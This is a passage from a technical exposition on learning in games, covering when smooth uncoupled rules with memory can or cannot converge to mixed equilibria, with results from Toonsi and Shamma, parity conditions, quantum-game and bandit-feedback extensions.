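The argument for small μ shows that these rules would fail even if payoffs were bounded. But the result depends on players seeing only their payoff vectors. Hart and Mas-Colell's definition of an uncoupled rule lets a player use its whole payoff function, and if player 1 knew its own payoffs, it could divide them by μ. The theorem also covers only linear memory, so it does not rule out a player who estimates the scale of its payoffs from past play.

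### Two games that no smooth rule can handle together

In the later theorem, knowing one's own payoff table does not help. Toonsi and Shamma give each of four players a fixed payoff table against one opponent, then connect the players either as two separate pairs or as a ring. Only players 1 and 3 face different opponents in the two games.

In a version with two actions, players 1 and 2 each earn 1 for matching their opponent and lose 1 for mismatching. Players 3 and 4 have the opposite payoffs.

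| | Pairs | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 wants to match | player 4 | player 2 |
| Player 2 wants to match | player 3 | player 3 |
| Player 3 wants to mismatch | player 2 | player 4 |
| Player 4 wants to mismatch | player 1 | player 1 |
| Eigenvalues at the even mix under gradient play | ±2i, ±2i | ±2, ±2i |
| Product of the eigenvalues | 16 | −16 |

The pairs play two separate games of matching pennies, so a forecast with any γ > 0 and a fast filter makes the even mix stable. In the ring, everyone is satisfied when players 1, 2 and 3 choose the same side of the coin and player 4 chooses the other. The ring therefore has two strict equilibria as well as the even mix, and the eigenvalue 2 makes the even mix unstable under any filtered forecast.

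The theorem extends this conflict to every smooth memory. Linearising the players' strategies and memories together gives an n × n matrix, where n is the total number of variables. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, their product, the determinant, has the sign of (−1)ⁿ. Rewiring the pairs into the ring makes players 1 and 3 swap the opponents they respond to, which swaps two columns of the matrix and so changes the sign of its determinant. Since n is the same for both matrices, at most one of the determinants can have the sign of (−1)ⁿ.

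This works only if players 2 and 4 do not respond directly to their own strategies, because such responses would stay in place when the columns were swapped. Toonsi and Shamma rule out these responses with the 2003 argument about small changes in another player's payoffs.

With ℓ actions per player, the rewiring swaps ℓ − 1 pairs of columns, so ℓ must be even for the sign to change. In Toonsi and Shamma's own example, each player has four actions and the roles are reversed, so a forecast reaches the mixed equilibrium in the ring but not in the pairs.

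Matching pennies and the coordination game also conflict in this way, because reversing the column player's payoffs changes the sign of the determinant. But a column player who knew its own payoff table could tell the two games apart and use a different rule in each. In the four-player games every table is the same, so a player would also have to know whom it was facing.

The existence theorem implies that no single game makes every higher-order rule fail, so at least two games are needed. Every smooth rule fails in at least one game of the pair, whereas each linear rule fails under rescaling at a value of μ that depends on the rule. Neither result shows that any rule fails in every game.

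### Rules that fall outside the theorem

The theorem assumes that the rule is deterministic and smooth, and that at equilibrium each player's memory has exactly one resting state. A rule that stored a guess about which game was being played would have several resting states, so the theorem would not cover it. The theorem also does not cover rules that search at random, such as the finite-memory search rules of 2006, which bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game.

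Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong show how storing a guess helps a player when strategies are quantum states. In their games, Bob has one dominant state, and Alice's best reply is a mirror image of it that no physical device can produce from an unknown state. Their impossibility result for four such games applies to an Alice without memory. If she can store a label for the state she believes Bob is playing, she can prepare the reply to that label and test the label on each new copy of Bob's state. She changes the label when it fails a test, which happens with probability at least δ if the label is wrong and never if it is correct.

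Two bits of memory are enough for the four games. In these games δ = ½, and the bound guarantees play within 0.01 of equilibrium after 86 rounds. For L possible states, the memory needs on the order of log L bits. But no finite memory is enough if Bob's state can be any pure state of a quantum bit, because a learner with finite memory converges exponentially fast or not at all, and quantum mechanics keeps the average error of any such mirroring device above 1/(N + 2) when it has N copies of the state. This rules out exact convergence but leaves open whether finite memory could bring Alice close to her best reply for every state.

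These limits are separate from the barrier Soleymani and colleagues found for finite-memory methods that must attract play to a whole loop of equilibria.

### Which equilibria a well-behaved memory can reach

The limits are stricter for rules with the asymptotic best-response property, which means that a player whose payoffs converge ends up playing a best response. Gradient play and replicator dynamics have this property, and adding stable memory preserves it.

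An unstable memory can break it, as it did for player 1 in the coordination game of the previous section. In Toonsi and Shamma's version of that example with replicator dynamics, player 1's memory changes constant payoffs of 1 and 0 to

1 − 10eᵗ and 10eᵗ

The worse action looks better by 19 at the start, and the error grows exponentially.

The previous section showed that such a memory is unavoidable here. The response factors show what it changes. Under gradient play in the same coordination game, a deviation can grow at a positive rate s whenever

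s² = a₁(s) a₂(s)

At s = 0 the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, and for large s the left side is larger. The two sides are therefore equal at some positive s, and play moves away from the even mix, unless a factor becomes infinite at a positive s, which can happen only if the memory is unstable.

For two players with filtered forecasts, the crossing is the positive solution of

s² + (λ − 1 − γλ)s − λ = 0

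As before, one solution is always positive. With λ = 50 and γ = 1 it is 7.6. Deviations grow at rate 1 without a forecast, so forecasting makes the players leave the even mix much faster. Forecasting speeds up their departure for every positive γ and λ, because the left side equals −γλ at s = 1, which puts the positive solution above 1.

In Toonsi and Shamma's example, player 1's factor is −(19s + 1)/(s − 1), which becomes infinite at s = 1. Player 1 responds to rapid changes about 19 times as strongly as it would without memory, and in the opposite direction. It acts as if it wanted to mismatch, so the game resembles matching pennies near the even mix.

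The same argument works for larger games. Let M be the matrix of gradient play at a completely mixed equilibrium. If the players' memories are stable, M must have an even number of positive real eigenvalues, counted with multiplicity. The parity interlacing principle shows that this condition is also sufficient for a single controller that sees everything. For separate players, a 1992 version of the principle can add further conditions.

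| Completely mixed equilibrium | Positive real eigenvalues of M | Can stable memory reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | yes |
| Jordan's game | 0 | yes |
| Two-player games with the same incentives as a zero-sum game | 0 | yes |
| Two-action coordination game | 1 | no |
| The four-player ring above | 1 | no |
| Matching on any of three actions earns 2, mismatching earns 1 | 2 | yes |

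The third row assumes that the equilibrium is isolated. In games with two players and two actions each, stable memory fails exactly when the game also has strict equilibria.

The parity condition is closely related to the index, which for a completely mixed equilibrium is +1 when the number of positive real eigenvalues is even and −1 when it is odd. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) describes equilibria of index −1 as unstable under any reasonable learning process, and the argument above extends this to rules with stable memory.

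The three-action game in the last row is a potential game, so any standard-order rule that always raises payoffs moves away from its even mix, as Du points out. Stable memory can nevertheless reach it, even if only player 1 has any. Represent the differences among the three actions' payoffs as a point in the plane, so that multiplying by a complex number rotates and stretches them. With e = exp(iπ/3), let player 1's factor be

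a(s) = [(e − 6e²)s² + 4s + e] / [s² + 4es + e]

The memory is stable because every zero of the denominator has a negative real part. If player 2 uses plain gradient play, deviations must satisfy s² = a(s), which simplifies to (s + e)⁴ = 0, so every deviation dies out at a rate of about ½. Both players have the asymptotic best-response property, yet together they approach a saddle point of the potential, where both would earn more by shifting together towards the same action. The property constrains a player only once payoffs have settled, so the player can move against its payoffs before then.

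In 2023, Toonsi and Shamma asked whether some game with a unique, completely mixed equilibrium can be stabilised only by unstable memory. In almost all games, a unique equilibrium has index +1 and so passes the parity test. If such a game exists, the obstacle to stabilising it with stable memory must come from the extra conditions for separate players.

### When players see only their own payoffs

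A weaker form of the existence theorem holds under bandit feedback. If the mixed equilibrium is stable under the continuous-time rule, play converges to it with positive probability. In Toonsi and Shamma's version, a player that earns a positive payoff R in round t moves its strategy a fraction δR/(t + 1) of the way towards the action it just played. Adding a constant to all payoffs makes them positive without changing the game. On average, this update follows replicator dynamics. The player updates its memory with the usual estimate of the payoff vector and keeps every action's probability above a small floor.

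The proof has to show that the variables stay bounded and that play still has some chance of coming near the equilibrium, no matter how long the game has run.

Stable memory stays bounded on its own. For unstable memory, Toonsi and Shamma add a damping term that grows with the memory's size and random noise that can bring the memory back near zero. The damping is negligible near equilibrium, so it does not affect local stability, but it can create new resting points elsewhere.

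Convergence is slow because the steps shrink. After T rounds, the players have covered about δ ln T units of continuous time. If the continuous-time rule halves the distance to equilibrium every 7 units, each halving multiplies the number of rounds by about 1,100 at δ = 1, and by more at smaller δ. The theorem shows that convergence is possible without seeing the payoff vector, but it does not give a practical method.

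### Does a rule tuned to one game learn?

Choosing a memory that works requires knowing M, which depends on everyone's payoffs, so whoever chooses it could have computed the equilibrium instead. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's half-joking conservation law, there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the rule. Here, much of it happens when the rules are chosen, before play starts. The players' success also depends on the unit in which they count their payoffs. If switching from dollars to cents can stop them from learning a game, they may not be learning much about it.

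However, if the payoffs change slightly and the equilibrium moves, these players can still find it with the same rules, although none of them knows where it is. A player with a memorised answer cannot do this. Ordinary rules such as optimistic gradient play need tuning too, and few people would conclude from this that optimistic players do not learn. In the game xy, optimistic gradient play converges with a step size of 0.1, but multiplying both players' payoffs by ten has the same effect as raising the step size to 1, which is above the limit of 0.58 for convergence.

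The comparison is limited because an optimistic player in a zero-sum game who knows only an upper bound on the payoffs can choose a step small enough to be safe in every game within that bound. In Jordan's game, the forecast can be too short as well as too long, so no cautious choice works for all scales. Toonsi and Shamma suggest that a natural rule might also have to behave the same way in strategically equivalent games. No linear higher-order gradient rule that reaches the equilibrium of Jordan's game would meet this requirement.
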